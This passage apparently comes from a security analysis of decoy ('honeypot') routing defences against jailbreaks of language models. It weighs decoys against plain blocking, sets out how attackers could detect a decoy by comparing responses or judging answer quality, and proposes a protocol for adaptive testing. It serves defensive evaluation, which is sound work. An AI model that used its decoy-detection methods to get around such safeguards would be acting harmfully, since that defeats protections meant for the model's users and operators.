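One such effect is that attackers who get a refusal know the prompt failed, so they reword it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, at least one of three would succeed 11.5% of the time, about the same as the decoy with a transfer rate of 0.8. Real attempts aren't independent, and a good router would catch many rewordings, but the calculation still makes plain blocking look better than it would be in practice. Attackers who believe the decoy's answers have less reason to keep trying. If they never use the result against the real model, the second term is zero.

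The defender may also learn from what the decoy records. With a transfer rate of 0.05, the decoy would match the attacker's 4% chance of success under plain blocking if the recordings helped raise the router's detection rate from 92% to 93%. With a transfer rate of 0.8, the attacker would still have an 8% chance even if the router detected every first attempt, because some attacks practised on the decoy would later get past it. To match plain blocking, the recordings would also have to make practised attacks easier to detect.

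There is little evidence on how much defenders learn this way. Jin couldn't measure an improvement in catching attacks, because the router had already caught all 496 public jailbreak prompts and all 83 disguised attacks in one set of tests. A defender who blocks requests can also record them, so the decoy adds only a record of what attackers do next. That record may be valuable if they reveal their aims but worth little if they repeat the same prompt.

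### How attackers might notice a decoy

All of these advantages depend on the attacker believing that the decoy is the real model. An attacker who can reach both models can send the same ordinary requests to each and compare the responses. If the decoy matches the real model on a share f of requests, the chance that n independent comparisons show no difference is fⁿ. At f = 0.93, the figure for HoneyRoute's replica on harmless requests, 42 comparisons give a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. Raising f to 0.99 increases the number of comparisons needed to only 299, which an automated attack could easily make.

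This overstates the risk for chatbots, because the real model's answers also vary, so the attacker would have to look for an unusually high rate of mismatches. A defender can make the comparison harder by treating linked accounts alike, but only if it knows which accounts belong together.

Attackers can also judge whether the answers are useful. In the study by Simko and colleagues, people rated the bait answers 1.48 out of 4 for making sense and 2.38 for relevance, while genuinely harmful answers scored 3.65 and 3.68. Someone who reads the answers would therefore often notice that something was wrong, although an attacker who knows little about the subject might not.

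Automated checking is less reliable. The stronger judge accepted 78.2% of the genuine answers and 36.1% of the bait. If an attacker started with equal numbers of each, filtering with this judge would raise the genuine share from 50% to 68% but discard about a fifth of the genuine answers. The bait still hinders an attacker who knows about it, unlike a decoy that works only if nobody suspects it.

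Differences in speed, ability or error messages could also reveal a decoy, as could a sudden change of behaviour mid-conversation. Jin lists attackers who probe for signs of a decoy among the threats that the HoneyRoute experiments don't fully cover. Suspicion can also mislead attackers, since they may mistake a poor answer from the real model for bait. How often this happens would depend on how common decoys are and how much the attacker knows about them.

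### What a fair test would include

Carlini and colleagues see very limited value in testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it. They also point out that failing to find a weakness by chance proves little. If one input in a billion makes a system fail, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding one, but an attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly. For a decoy, a fair test could go as follows:

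1. Write down what the attacker knows and can do. They should know the whole design, including that a decoy exists, but not secrets that the defender can replace and they can't extract.
2. Let the attacker work on the decoy until they find attacks that succeed there.
3. Send those attacks directly to the real model to measure the transfer rate.
4. Let the attacker adapt them and send them through the complete system, to measure how many get past the router.
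5. Give other attackers the same time and number of requests against plain blocking, and let them practise on public models.
6. Ask the attackers which answers they think came from the decoy, and check how often they are right.

Step 5 matters because a decoy that would otherwise help attackers can look harmless when public surrogates are already good enough. The test should also let attackers combine the decoy with those surrogates. It should report the share of attackers who eventually succeed, since a success rate per request would hide the benefit of discouraging further attempts.

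The attacks should include methods designed for transfer, with both untargeted and targeted goals for image classifiers. For language models, the attackers should try both rewritten and optimised prompts, and people should check a sample of the answers that the judge counts as successes.

A fair test of a defence also stays within the conditions its designers claim it can handle. Carlini and colleagues don't count an attack outside those conditions as a break. For example, stealing the real model's parameters wouldn't refute luring, because its designers acknowledge that it fails in that case. It would still show that luring is the wrong defence for a product that attackers can take apart.

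Finally, the test needs to include ordinary users and a realistic majority of harmless requests. Otherwise, the defender could make the decoy look better by lowering the router's threshold, which would catch more attacks but also send more honest users to the wrong model.
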